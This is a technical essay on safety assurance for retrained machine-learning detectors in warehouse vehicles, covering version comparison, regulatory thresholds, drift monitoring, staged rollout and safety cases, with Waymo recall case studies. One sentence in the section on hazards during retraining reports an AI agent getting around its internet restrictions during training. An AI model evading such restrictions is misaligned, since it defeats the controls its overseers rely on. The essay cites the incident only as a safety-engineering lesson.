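Because so little can be learned from the weights, the supplier has to compare the two versions' responses to the same cases. For example, it might run both versions of the detector on 10,000 recorded cases and find that errors fall from 500 to 400.

| | April correct | April wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March correct | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| March wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
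| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

April corrects 300 of March's errors but makes 200 that March did not, so half of its errors are new. The improvement is real. A standard check divides the difference between the two kinds of change by the square root of their sum:

z = (300 − 200) / √(300 + 200) ≈ 4.5.

If the versions were equally accurate, a difference this large would be very unlikely. But the result applies only to the total, which counts a needless stop and a missed person equally. Suppose the 300 corrected errors were 250 needless stops and 50 missed people, and the 200 new errors are 50 needless stops and 150 missed people. The April version would then make 100 fewer errors overall but miss 100 more people.

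Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, used the term "negative flips" for cases that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong, and measured them in image classifiers. Their training method reduced these flips by giving extra weight to matching the old model on cases it got right. Using a group of networks as the old model reduced the flips further.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied how updates affect users. People who work with an AI system learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In the experiments, a more accurate update could make the person and the system perform worse together. The paper measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. For the April detector, this is 9,300 / 9,500, or about 98%. Warehouse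 workers who know that the vehicle often fails to stop at the end of one rack wait there, but they won't know to wait at a different rack where only the new version fails.

Two later papers address cases closer to monthly retraining. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann et al., 2023) studied text classifiers retrained after new data arrived. Using weights partway between those of the old and new models reduced negative flips while keeping the gain in accuracy. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) found the same kind of regression in updated language models, and its method cut negative flips by up to 40% when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1. These reductions are useful, but a safety engineer still has to examine the remaining flips.

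Some flips are unrelated to the new images, because two networks trained on identical data can give different results for the same case if they started from different random weights. The supplier can estimate this effect by training the March version again from different random weights and counting the flips between the two runs. Flips that arise this way can still be harmful.

An engineer could look through all 200 new errors in a day or so and see whether they share a posture, a place or a kind of clothing. These cases should not come from the acceptance test, which has to stay independent of training.

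A comparison could find no new errors and still miss rare ones. By the test-count formula used for validation, 10,000 cases without a negative flip show, at 99% confidence, only that flips affect fewer than about 1 case in 2,200. A vehicle that brakes for people 10,000 times a year could therefore still have four or five new misses a year, about the same increase that made design B's vehicle several times less safe for the people around it. Behavioural comparison finds common regressions well, but detecting rare ones still requires counting scanner stops in service.

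### Hazards during retraining

The requirement to consider safety during the modification is easy to neglect when a model is trained offline, because no vehicle moves during training. The danger begins when engineers first try the new version on a real vehicle. Until validation is complete, they should assume that the vehicle may not stop for people, so a trial of design A needs a closed aisle or a temporary guard. A trial of design B can rely on its scanner, provided that nobody disables it to test the camera model alone.

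Training can itself be hazardous when the model can act on the outside world as it learns. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI had paused a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions. For such a system, the impact analysis has to cover the training run as well as the resulting model.

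### Three changes to the warehouse vehicle

The supplier now considers three changes: a month of new images from the usual buildings, a replacement camera, and permission to drive outdoors between two buildings.

| Change | Returns to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A month of new images | Stage 10, realisation | The hazards and requirements are the same, but the model is new |
| A new camera | Stage 9, system safety requirements specification | The braking function is the same, but the specification of its sensor is not |
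| Outdoor use | Stage 1, concept | The surroundings, the hazards and possibly the applicable law are different |

The supplier retrains the model with the new images, compares its behaviour with the previous version's, loads it onto the vehicles and validates it. In design A, this modifies the safety function. In design B, the detector is part of the ordinary control system, and the scanner's validation still holds as long as demands on the scanner stay within the rate the designers assumed. If they rise above that rate, retraining with new images will not be enough. In the model of operation in IEC's 1997 draft, a higher demand rate than predicted leads to a revised risk analysis, which means returning to stage 3.

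The new camera still has to let the detector recognise a person at 2.5 metres within 0.3 seconds. But the stage 9 specification needs new values for resolution, field of view and delay, and the old recordings are no longer a fair test because they come from a different lens and sensor. To compare the versions, the supplier could mount both cameras on one vehicle and film the same approaches with each. If the new camera added 0.1 seconds to the recognition time and the supplier could not save that time elsewhere, the vehicle would travel another 0.15 metres before braking, raising the required distance to 2.65 metres. The work would then have to return to the overall safety requirements at stage 4.

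Returning to stage 9 could also leave the planning documents out of date, because the planning in stages 6 to 8 would not be repeated. The new camera may need different cleaning and calibration, so the impact analysis should list the maintenance plan as a document to revise.

Outdoor use goes back furthest because the original team never studied the yard. It may have slopes, lorries, visitors and wet ground. If rain halves the vehicle's deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance becomes

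0.45 + 1.5² / (2 × 0.5) = 2.7 metres,

compared with about 1.6 metres indoors. A scanner set for the warehouse would brake more than a metre too late. Retraining the camera model on rainy images would not correct this, and design B would have lost the guard on which its safety argument depends. Software engineers might describe the yard as a small extension, since the same code and network would run there, but it requires almost the entire lifecycle again.

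### Legal thresholds for a significant change

The law uses different tests from IEC 61508 to decide when a change needs outside approval. A retrained version can require a return to stage 10 without crossing any legal threshold.

| Rules | When a change crosses the threshold | Retraining planned from the start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | It was not planned in the initial assessment and affects compliance, or it alters the intended purpose | Usually below the threshold |
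| EU Machinery Regulation | The manufacturer did not plan it, it adds a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary | Usually below the threshold |
| US medical device rules | It could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or it is a major change in intended use | Needs a new submission if significant, unless an authorised plan covers it |
| UN Regulation 156 | The update affects the vehicle's type approval | Assessed release by release |

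#### Machinery

The Machinery Regulation has the narrowest definition. Article 3(16) covers physical and digital modifications made after a machine goes on sale. The modification must create a new hazard or increase a risk in a way that requires either guards or protective devices that involve changes to the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Suppose an unplanned retraining makes design A's detector miss more people, and the remedy is to retrain it again. The risk has increased, but the remedy does not require a new guard, so it is doubtful that the definition applies. Even if it does not apply, the vehicle still has to be safe, so the supplier should not treat this as permission to release the version.

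A version below the threshold for a substantial modification can still need approval. If an independent body has certified design A by examining a sample vehicle, the manufacturer must tell that body about any modifications that may affect the vehicle's conformity and get additional approval for them. For a supplier with monthly releases, this duty may be more demanding than the rules on substantial modifications.

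According to *Machine head* (Murphy, 2026), the old Machinery Directive gave little guidance on when a retrofit required a new CE mark, but under the new Regulation, whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on a manufacturer's duties. Those duties cover the modification and any part of the machine whose safety it affects. A warehouse operator who retrained the detector on its own footage without the supplier's agreement could take on these duties. Non-professional users are exempt.

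Murphy also describes a log of software interventions and updates, which must remain available for five years after each upload. With monthly releases, each vehicle's log would cover about sixty versions at any time. The log is required whether or not a release counts as substantial.

#### The AI Act and the Omnibus

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a modification can be substantial without requiring new guards. An unplanned change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and robustness. A change of intended purpose can also be enough. The European Union's 2026 Omnibus amended other definitions in Article 3 but did not change this one.

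The Omnibus changed how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation interact. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis from a French occupational-risk body, concludes that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need separate assessments of an AI safety component under the AI Act and of the complete machine. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, but they will go into Annex III, so the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3 will stay the same. The new requirements must reflect AI Act provisions including Article 17, on quality management, which covers procedures for managing modifications. The supplier should therefore expect a duty to control retraining even if no single release is a substantial modification. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, the supplier may use those published under the AI Act to show conformity.

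The European Commission's awaited guidelines on substantial modification are unlikely to settle every dispute. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the same would presumably hold for later guidelines. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported in November 2025 that separate Commission guidance for machinery was expected during 2026.

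#### Medical devices

For devices without an authorised change plan, FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017) breaks the American test into questions, such as whether the change creates a new cause of serious harm, needs a new risk control or could significantly affect clinical performance. A change that only returns the device to its cleared specification usually needs no new submission. Retraining after drift rarely restores the old behaviour and nothing else, though manufacturers might want to describe it that way.

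The EU threshold can be lower. For the highest-risk devices, the Medical Device Regulation requires an independent body to approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use, even if the effect would not be significant.

#### Road vehicles

UN Regulation 156, on vehicle software updates, would cover a driverless delivery van on public roads but not a warehouse vehicle. It focuses on the manufacturer's system for managing updates, which an approval authority must certify. The certificate lasts up to three years. Before each release, the manufacturer records whether the update affects any approved system, or adds or alters functions that did not exist at approval. If the approval has to be extended, the software receives a new identification number, which inspectors can use to check that the vehicle matches its approval.

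The regulation also covers safety during an update. If the update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. If installing an update while the vehicle is moving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive it until the installation is complete. IEC 61508 leaves engineers to work out such measures in the impact analysis.

### Many small changes

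A series of releases, each too small to matter on its own, may add up to a new detector. IEC's 1997 draft requires an impact analysis to consider other changes in progress but does not mention the combined effect of earlier ones. The definitions in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation likewise refer to a single change or modification.

A simple model shows how large the combined effect could be. Suppose every version makes 400 errors in the same 10,000 cases. Each monthly release corrects 50 of them and introduces 50 new ones. The accuracy stays at 96% all year, and no release changes the outcome in more than 1% of cases. Let W be the number of cases that the first version got right and the current version gets wrong. Each month, one in eight of the current errors is corrected, and 50 of the 9,600 correct cases become errors, so

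next month's W = (7/8)W + (50/9,600)(9,600 − W).

W rises from zero to about 312 over twelve releases. By then, more than three-quarters of the detector's errors are ones that the first approved version did not make, even though monthly accuracy has stayed constant.

The model assumes that errors appear and disappear at random. In practice, the same difficult cases tend to go wrong repeatedly, so the true figure would probably be lower. But a smaller number of new errors could be more dangerous if they cluster, for example if most of them involved people on ladders.

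This differs from bio-creep, in which average performance declines. The warehouse plan compares detection rates with those of the first approved version, which would reveal bio-creep. But it would miss a new version that corrected all the old errors for a posture and made as many new ones for the same posture. To find such changes, the supplier must compare the two versions case by case. It must also keep the first version and the software needed to run it in working order, so that the first version can process new recordings too.

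The supplier could then set a limit on accumulated change. For instance, it might repeat the full validation and review the hazard analysis whenever the current version, tested on 10,000 cases, makes more than 100 errors that the last fully assessed version did not make. In the simple model, this would happen at the third release. The limit is a matter of judgement, but it provides a way to measure the total change across a series of releases, which CERRE's proposed periodic check would also need. Under a comparable CASS rule for software that relies on its past record in service, a supplier who wants to count an unbroken series of releases as one product must justify this with figures.

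FDA's 2017 guidance has the clearest rule on cumulative changes. A manufacturer compares each modified device with the version FDA most recently cleared, not with the previous version, and considers the combined effect of all changes since that clearance. Machinery suppliers could adopt the same rule voluntarily.

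## Operation: detecting drift, releasing updates and reversing them

The tests for a new people detector use past recordings of the warehouse. Clothing, lighting and stock keep changing after release, and the supplier has to notice when the detector no longer detects people reliably. The supplier also has to install each new version on 200 vehicles without exposing everyone at once to a fault that the tests missed, and it needs a safe way to reverse the update if one appears.

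### Comparing operating records with the risk analysis

IEC's 1997 draft requires operators to record the time and cause of each demand on a safety system, and how the system performed. They must also log audit results, faults found during maintenance, and every modification to the safety system, the equipment or its control system. Design B's detector is part of the control system, so each monthly release belongs in the log even though the laser scanner stays the same. An engineer who notices more scanner stops can then check whether the increase began with a release.

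The draft includes an example procedure for using these records. Systematic failures lead to a modification request. Demands and random hardware failures go into a database, and engineers compare their rates with those assumed in the risk analysis. If demands are more frequent than predicted, the engineers revise the risk analysis and, if the existing protection no longer reduces the risk enough, request a modification.

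This loop suits retrained systems well. It depends on rates measured in service, so engineers can use it without understanding the network's weights, and a supplier who retrains every month can regularly act on the results. Its weakness is that it starts from events that somebody can record. If design A's detector misses a person who then steps aside, the system registers no demand or fault and logs nothing. Routine tests may not reveal the problem either, because a technician could find the camera, computer and brakes in perfect order while the detector misses more people because the staff have new dark jackets. The draft's list of records does not include the inputs, so the supplier has to add them.

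### Drift in the inputs and drift in the correct answers

Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the correct output. The frequency with which each combination occurs is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x),

where P(x) describes which inputs arrive and P(y | x) describes which output is correct for a given input. Input drift is a change in P(x). The dark jackets are an example, since a person in one is still a person, but such images used to be rare. When US hospitals adopted a new system of diagnosis codes in 2015, the inputs to many medical models changed even though the patients did not.

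Drift in the input-output relation is a change in P(y | x). Suppose the vehicle should drive past people standing behind a clean glass partition beside the aisle. If staff remove the glass, the pictures look almost the same, but the vehicle should now brake.

A supplier can detect input drift without knowing the correct answers, by comparing old and new inputs. To confirm that the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, it needs correct answers for recent cases, or at least a substitute such as an accident or a scanner stop. Input drift can be harmless. For example, repainting the floor would alter every image but might not affect the detection of people.

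### Detection methods

| Method | Needs correct answers? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the distribution of inputs with a reference period | No | Cannot tell harmful changes from harmless ones |
| Compare the model's outputs or confidence scores | No | A model can be confidently wrong |
| Count disagreements with a second sensor or model | No | Errors common to both stay hidden |
| Label a sample of recent cases | Yes | Slow and expensive when errors are rare |
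| Count harmful or near-harmful events | Partly, since each event reveals an error | Gives no warning before the first event |

A common test for drift in a single measurement, such as image brightness, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every brightness level, an analyst calculates the share of old images and the share of new images that are darker than that level. The test uses the largest gap between the two shares. With 100 images from each period, the gap must reach about 23 percentage points to be significant at the 1% level. With 100,000 images from each, about 0.7 points is enough, so a large fleet will produce alarms about changes that don't matter. Testing many measurements also produces false alarms. A supplier who runs 50 independent tests a day at the 1% level should expect at least one false alarm on about 39% of days.

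For counts of events, a cumulative sum can reveal a trend that the warehouse plan's limit of 20 scanner stops a month usually misses, such as a doubling from the normal 8 or so. The supplier could keep a running total, S, and update it each month:

new S = max(0, old S + stops − 12).

In a normal month S falls towards zero, but after a doubling it grows by about 5 a month. If the supplier investigates whenever S exceeds 10, it will respond to a lasting doubling in about three months on average, compared with about six for the monthly limit. False alarms would occur less than once in 80 years on average.

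### The cost of late or missing labels

If each of the 200 vehicles has to brake for people 10,000 times a year, the fleet has about 38,000 such encounters a week. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take more than 100 hours. Checking a sample would find few misses, because if the detector misses 0.5 people in 10,000, a reviewer has to check 20,000 encounters on average to find one.

In design B, the scanner provides many of the labels automatically, because a scanner stop for a person indicates a case that the camera model missed or recognised too late. The count of these stops still leaves out people who stepped aside before the scanner had to act. Design A has no such source of labels.

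In medicine, the correct answer may arrive months after the prediction, or never. If a model predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 90 days, the supplier has to wait 90 days for complete results. With monthly releases, the supplier would replace the model about three times before it could fully assess the first version's predictions. Monitoring the inputs can give an earlier warning of drift, but it cannot show that the predictions are still correct.

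### Evidence that unchanged models degrade

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied how a model's quality changes with time since its last training. They tested four standard kinds of model on data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather. According to *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time*, a summary of the study in Towards Data Science, the study used 32 datasets and 91% of the models degraded.

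That share measures how common degradation was, not how severe, and it is not an ageing rate for a people detector. The study is still strong evidence against assuming that a frozen model remains as good as it was at approval. Vela and colleagues also distinguish ageing from data drift, which suggests that a supplier should measure the model's performance as well as changes in its inputs.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind it, made by the software company Epic Systems, had started to raise spurious alerts as the pandemic changed the hospital's patients. Covid-19 also causes fever, so fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before, and the drift affected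 this relation as well as the model's inputs.

The problem extended beyond Michigan. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that daily alerts from the Epic model rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were probably sicker, but staff had more alerts to check during an emergency.

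Retraining can help when data shifts. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025) used past records from seven Toronto hospitals to test a monitor that needs no labels. When the monitor triggered retraining, a model that predicts deaths in hospital performed better during the pandemic. Because the test used past records, the retrained model's predictions did not affect patients' treatment.

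### Evidence that retraining can do harm

A model that affects treatment also affects the data used to train its next version. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms, 200 would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags the pattern, doctors treat the patients early, and only 100 deteriorate. The retrained model then estimates the risk at 10% instead of 20%, because its training data reflect the early treatment. If the alert threshold is 15%, the new version stops flagging these patients, and 200 of the next 1,000 deteriorate.

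Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, a simulation based on about 130,000 intensive-care admissions. Their models predicted death and acute kidney injury. With sensitivity held at 90%, the models lost 9% to 39% of their specificity after one retraining, so they raised more false alarms while finding the same share of true cases. In a real hospital, the loss would depend on how often doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works.

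Errors in the recorded answers can also accumulate. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated clinicians whose trust in a model influenced the labels used for its updates. If clinicians accept a false alarm and record it as a true case, the next version learns to repeat the error. The warehouse supplier could create a similar loop by letting the current detector label the next month's images. If the detector missed a kneeling person, the training data would label that image as an empty aisle.

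To avoid these loops, the supplier has to record what the model recommended and what people did, and obtain some labels independently of the model. A person can label the warehouse images, but no label shows what would have happened to a treated hospital patient without treatment. Analysts can estimate this from treatment records, but only with assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. Withholding alerts from a random group would give better data, but could harm those patients.

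The training method can also add errors. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training text about AI systems that process personal data, distinguishes full retraining from incremental updates, which start from the existing model. Incremental updates are faster, but they can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model had learned. For example, updating the detector on a month of summer images might make it worse in winter light. Many organisations use incremental updates for urgent changes and do a full retraining every month or year.

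### Feedback loops and monitoring in the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The article clearly covers systems that learn in service, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that the provider retrains offline. Because it refers to biased outputs, it may also not cover loops that begin with correct ones, as in the 1,000-patient example. A cautious provider would treat both cases as covered.

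Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect, document and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and to use it to check that the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the analysis must include interactions with other AI systems. Providers must base this monitoring on a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The article resembles IEC's loop but does not mention drift or set a threshold rate above which the provider must act, so the plan has to specify what to measure and which readings require a response.

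Neither article applies directly to the warehouse vehicle, because the 2026 Omnibus removed machinery from their scope. Both are still useful models for the vehicle's monitoring plan.

### Parallel running and staged release

Before a new version controls anything, the supplier can run it in shadow mode. The new detector processes the same images as the old one on the same vehicles, but only the old one can command the brake. Engineers then review the cases in which the two disagree. If the detectors disagree in 1% of the fleet's encounters, there are about 380 cases a week, which take roughly an hour to review at ten seconds each. Unlike the stored recordings, these cases show the warehouse as it is now.

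Shadow mode does not reveal people whom both versions fail to detect. It also cannot fully show how the vehicle would behave under the new version, because the new version's decisions never affect the vehicle. Once the old version brakes, for example, every later image comes from a slower vehicle, even if the new version would not have braked.

Staged release fills that gap by putting a few vehicles under the new version's control first. The table uses the earlier rates of 0.5 scanner stops per vehicle per year for a good version and 5 for a bad one.

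| Stage | Expected stops, good version | Expected stops, bad version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 vehicles for one week | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 50 vehicles for two weeks | 1.0 | 9.6 |

The first stage will reveal a version that fails constantly, but the bad version has a 38% chance of getting through it with no stops. The second stage is much more informative. If the supplier decides beforehand to withdraw the version after four or more stops in that stage, it will wrongly withdraw a good version about 1.7% of the time and let a bad one through about 1.4% of the time. The two stages take three weeks of a monthly cycle, so a supplier who wants this protection cannot release to the whole fleet on the first day of the month.

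The fifty vehicles should also be representative of the fleet. If they all work in bright buildings, a good result is weak evidence of how the update will perform in dim ones. The limit must be set before release, because a manager under schedule pressure can otherwise find a reason to wait for one more scanner stop. In design A, even the first stage needs a temporary guard.

### When going back is unsafe

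To return to an earlier version, the supplier should restore the complete tested configuration, including the model's weights, the software that runs it and any settings that changed with it, such as the confidence threshold for braking. The supplier should also check that every vehicle has that configuration.

Even a correctly restored version can be unsafe if the environment has since changed. Suppose the June detector misses people who kneel, and engineers discover that the fault began in April. The March version detects kneeling people but often misses people in the dark jackets that staff received in May, whom the June version detects. Older versions are more likely to be unsuited to the current environment, and going back several releases may also undo repairs to other faults.

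The supplier can prepare for this by keeping the previous version in shadow mode after its replacement takes control. The supplier then knows how the previous version performs on today's images and doesn't have to rely on old test results. If neither version is good enough, the vehicles can stop or run under tighter limits. Halving their speed to 0.75 metres per second reduces the stopping distance from about 1.6 metres to 0.5, assuming the same delay and deceleration. Under IEC's 1997 draft, planners should specify such limits for operation during a fault, and the conditions for removing them.

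Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, used limits of this kind in April 2026 after one of its cars detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed down but did not stop. That day, the company restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. The recall report it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), covers software dating back to March 2022, so there was probably no recent fault-free version to restore. The permanent remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May, and NHTSA (2026) required an amended report describing it.

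Lifting a restriction needs as much care as imposing one. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving in April after six events in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The restrictions were to last until Waymo had put measures in place to improve awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo imposed restrictions again until it had found and addressed the root causes. The April condition for lifting the restrictions appears to have been too specific to one form of the problem.

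### Waymo's recall over school buses

An earlier recall shows how changing one part of a driving system can expose a fault in another. Waymo's software already included features to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also written by Waymo, a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software classified some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as possibly being in the way, and they drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo does not say in the report whether the change involved retraining a model, but a retrained prediction model could cause the same kind of fault.

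The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, though engineers linked it to the fault only later. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation. In its opening document, NHTSA (2025) reported that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. During October, Waymo's engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent and found the cause.

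Waymo later attributed 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A million miles of ordinary test driving would have had a more than 40% chance of producing no citations. Citations undercount the events, but this rate suggests why tests aimed at school buses are more useful than mileage alone.

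On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule. It rolled the correction out in steps between 5 and 17 November, after what the NHTSA filing calls only "successful validation". The filing gives no number of tests, list of situations or pass mark, so an outsider cannot judge how strong that evidence was. Restoring software from before 20 August might have removed the fault sooner, but it would have undone more than two months of other changes. Waymo did not explain in the filing why it released a correction instead of restoring the older software.

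Violations continued during the rollout. In a letter to Waymo, the Austin, Texas, school district counted 19 since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at the times the district had requested, whether it had a suitable fix, and whether it planned a recall. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported that the district's count had reached 20 by early December. Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after it had finished installing the remedy.

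The correction did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, reports that the assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past the extended stop arms. No crash occurred. The car was right to stop, but the assistant's answer undid that precaution. Testing the software alone could not have covered this failure, because the assistant was part of the system in service.

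In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents identified in its original investigation had occurred after Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025. This is a serious warning about the remedy, but it does not show that the update made the cars worse, because the later period was longer and the count is not adjusted for miles driven or encounters with buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that it had received no citations since March. Schools are closed for much of the summer, so part of that period provided few opportunities for the fault to appear.

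## Keeping the safety case current as versions change

Every release of the people detector produces test results, shadow-mode comparisons and operating records. The supplier must work out which of its safety claims these results support, and which still depend on tests of versions no longer running on any vehicle. A safety case helps because it sets out what each result is meant to show. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, notes that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in the UK need one before approval. But most safety cases describe a system at a single moment.

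### Claims, arguments and evidence

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define the three building blocks. A claim is a true-or-false statement about something. Evidence is an artefact, such as a test report, that establishes facts. An argument is the rule that connects the two. For the warehouse vehicle, they might look like this:

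- Claim: the vehicle stops before it reaches a person in the aisle.
- Evidence: in staged approaches, the April detector reported people while they were still at least 2.1 metres away. In separate brake tests, the vehicle stopped within 1.6 metres.
- Argument: a vehicle that needs 1.6 metres to stop, and has 2.1 metres, stops with half a metre to spare.

A full safety case has many such steps, which engineers often draw as a tree with the top claim at the root. Lee and colleagues explain that in traditional engineering, the case changes little after validation until the next design change.

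Denney, Pai and Habli proposed an alternative in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation, where organisations already monitored safety in service. According to *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), the new element was connecting that monitoring to actions that modify the argument. Engineers would then trace a bad reading to a particular claim and be required to respond.

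"Dynamic" can refer to changes within seconds or over months. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) separates runtime assurance, which covers a system in operation, from evolution-time assurance, which restores confidence after an update. A supplier who retrains offline needs both, but the monthly release decision depends mainly on evolution-time assurance.

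### Four steps from retraining to release

1. Link. For every item of evidence, engineers record the version it came from and everything else it depends on, such as the camera or the vehicle's speed.
2. Detect. After a change, a query finds the evidence that depends on whatever changed, and marks the claims above it as unsupported.
3. Re-run. The supplier repeats the affected tests and analyses on the new version.
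4. Hold. The new version stays off the vehicles until every claim has valid support again.

The table applies the first two steps to a monthly retraining of design B, the vehicle with the independent laser scanner.

| Evidence | Depends on | After a monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Results of 1,000 staged approaches | Weights, confidence threshold, camera, recordings | Invalid, but the supplier can re-run it before release |
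| Stopping distance of 1.6 metres | Speed, load, brakes, floor | Still valid |
| Analysis of joint failures of camera and scanner | Scanner, camera, shared brake | Still valid if the analysis does not rely on the model's errors |
| Rate of scanner stops for people | Weights, working practices in the buildings | Invalid, and only time in service can replace it |

The last row makes step 4 difficult, because the supplier will never release anything if it first waits for a measured rate of scanner stops in the new version. It can instead make a narrower claim for the first few vehicles of a staged release, and widen the claim as results arrive. Abeywickrama and colleagues use the label "deferred evidence" for claims that engineers can settle only in operation or after a change.

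Step 2 is hard to do by hand in a large safety case. *Leveraging Artifact Trees to Evolve and Reuse Safety Cases* (Ankit, Khoshmanesh and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for finding the parts that a system change affects. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that maintenance was still largely manual and error-prone, and that impact analyses tended to be too pessimistic, so engineers repeated work unnecessarily. When a network is retrained, engineers should assume that everything that depends on the weights is affected. The links save work on the rest, such as the brake tests.

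Software can enforce step 4. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes release pipelines that express requirements as machine-readable rules and block an update if the model misses a safety threshold or if nobody can verify where it came from.

### Queries on a factory vehicle's safety case

Cheng and colleagues built a prototype of the linking and detection steps for their factory vehicle, which uses a camera to decide when to brake. They turned each piece of evidence or assumption into a measurable quantity or a logical formula, and tagged it with terms such as "detection" and "braking distance". After a change, an engineer searches for the relevant tags, and the software checks which formulas are still true.

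One formula covers their assumption that false stops are only a nuisance. In simplified form, it requires the vehicle behind to keep a gap at least as long as its own maximum braking distance. Suppose the site requires a gap of 2 metres. A following vehicle that needs 1.6 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second satisfies the condition. If the site raises the speed limit to 2 metres per second, with the same delay and brakes, the stopping distance becomes

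2 × 0.3 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 2.6 metres,

and the formula is false. The false stops are now a safety problem, although nobody has retrained the detector.

Cheng and colleagues sort changes into three grades. If all the evidence is still valid, the engineer updates the stored parameters and closes the task. If some of it is no longer valid, the team tries to make it valid again, for instance by collecting more data. If the safety argument itself no longer fits the system, people have to restructure it. Replacing an object detector with a model that labels every pixel would require this, because the new model fails in different ways.

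Most monthly retraining should fall into the first two grades. The prototype displays the argument as a tree and highlights invalid evidence in red. However, it is a research tool, and its designers recommend the approach particularly for early prototyping. Its searches also depend on tags that people add, so a search for "braking distance" would miss the rear-collision assumption if nobody had given it that tag. Cheng and colleagues accept that an argument may have gaps, and suggest repeating some tests even when every item appears valid.

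### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless cars, uses safety performance indicators to connect a system's operation to its safety case. Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that each indicator belongs to a claim, and that a reading beyond the indicator's threshold counts as a violation of that claim. The number of pallets moved per hour is not a safety performance indicator because it isn't tied to a claim in the safety case. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents, while leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

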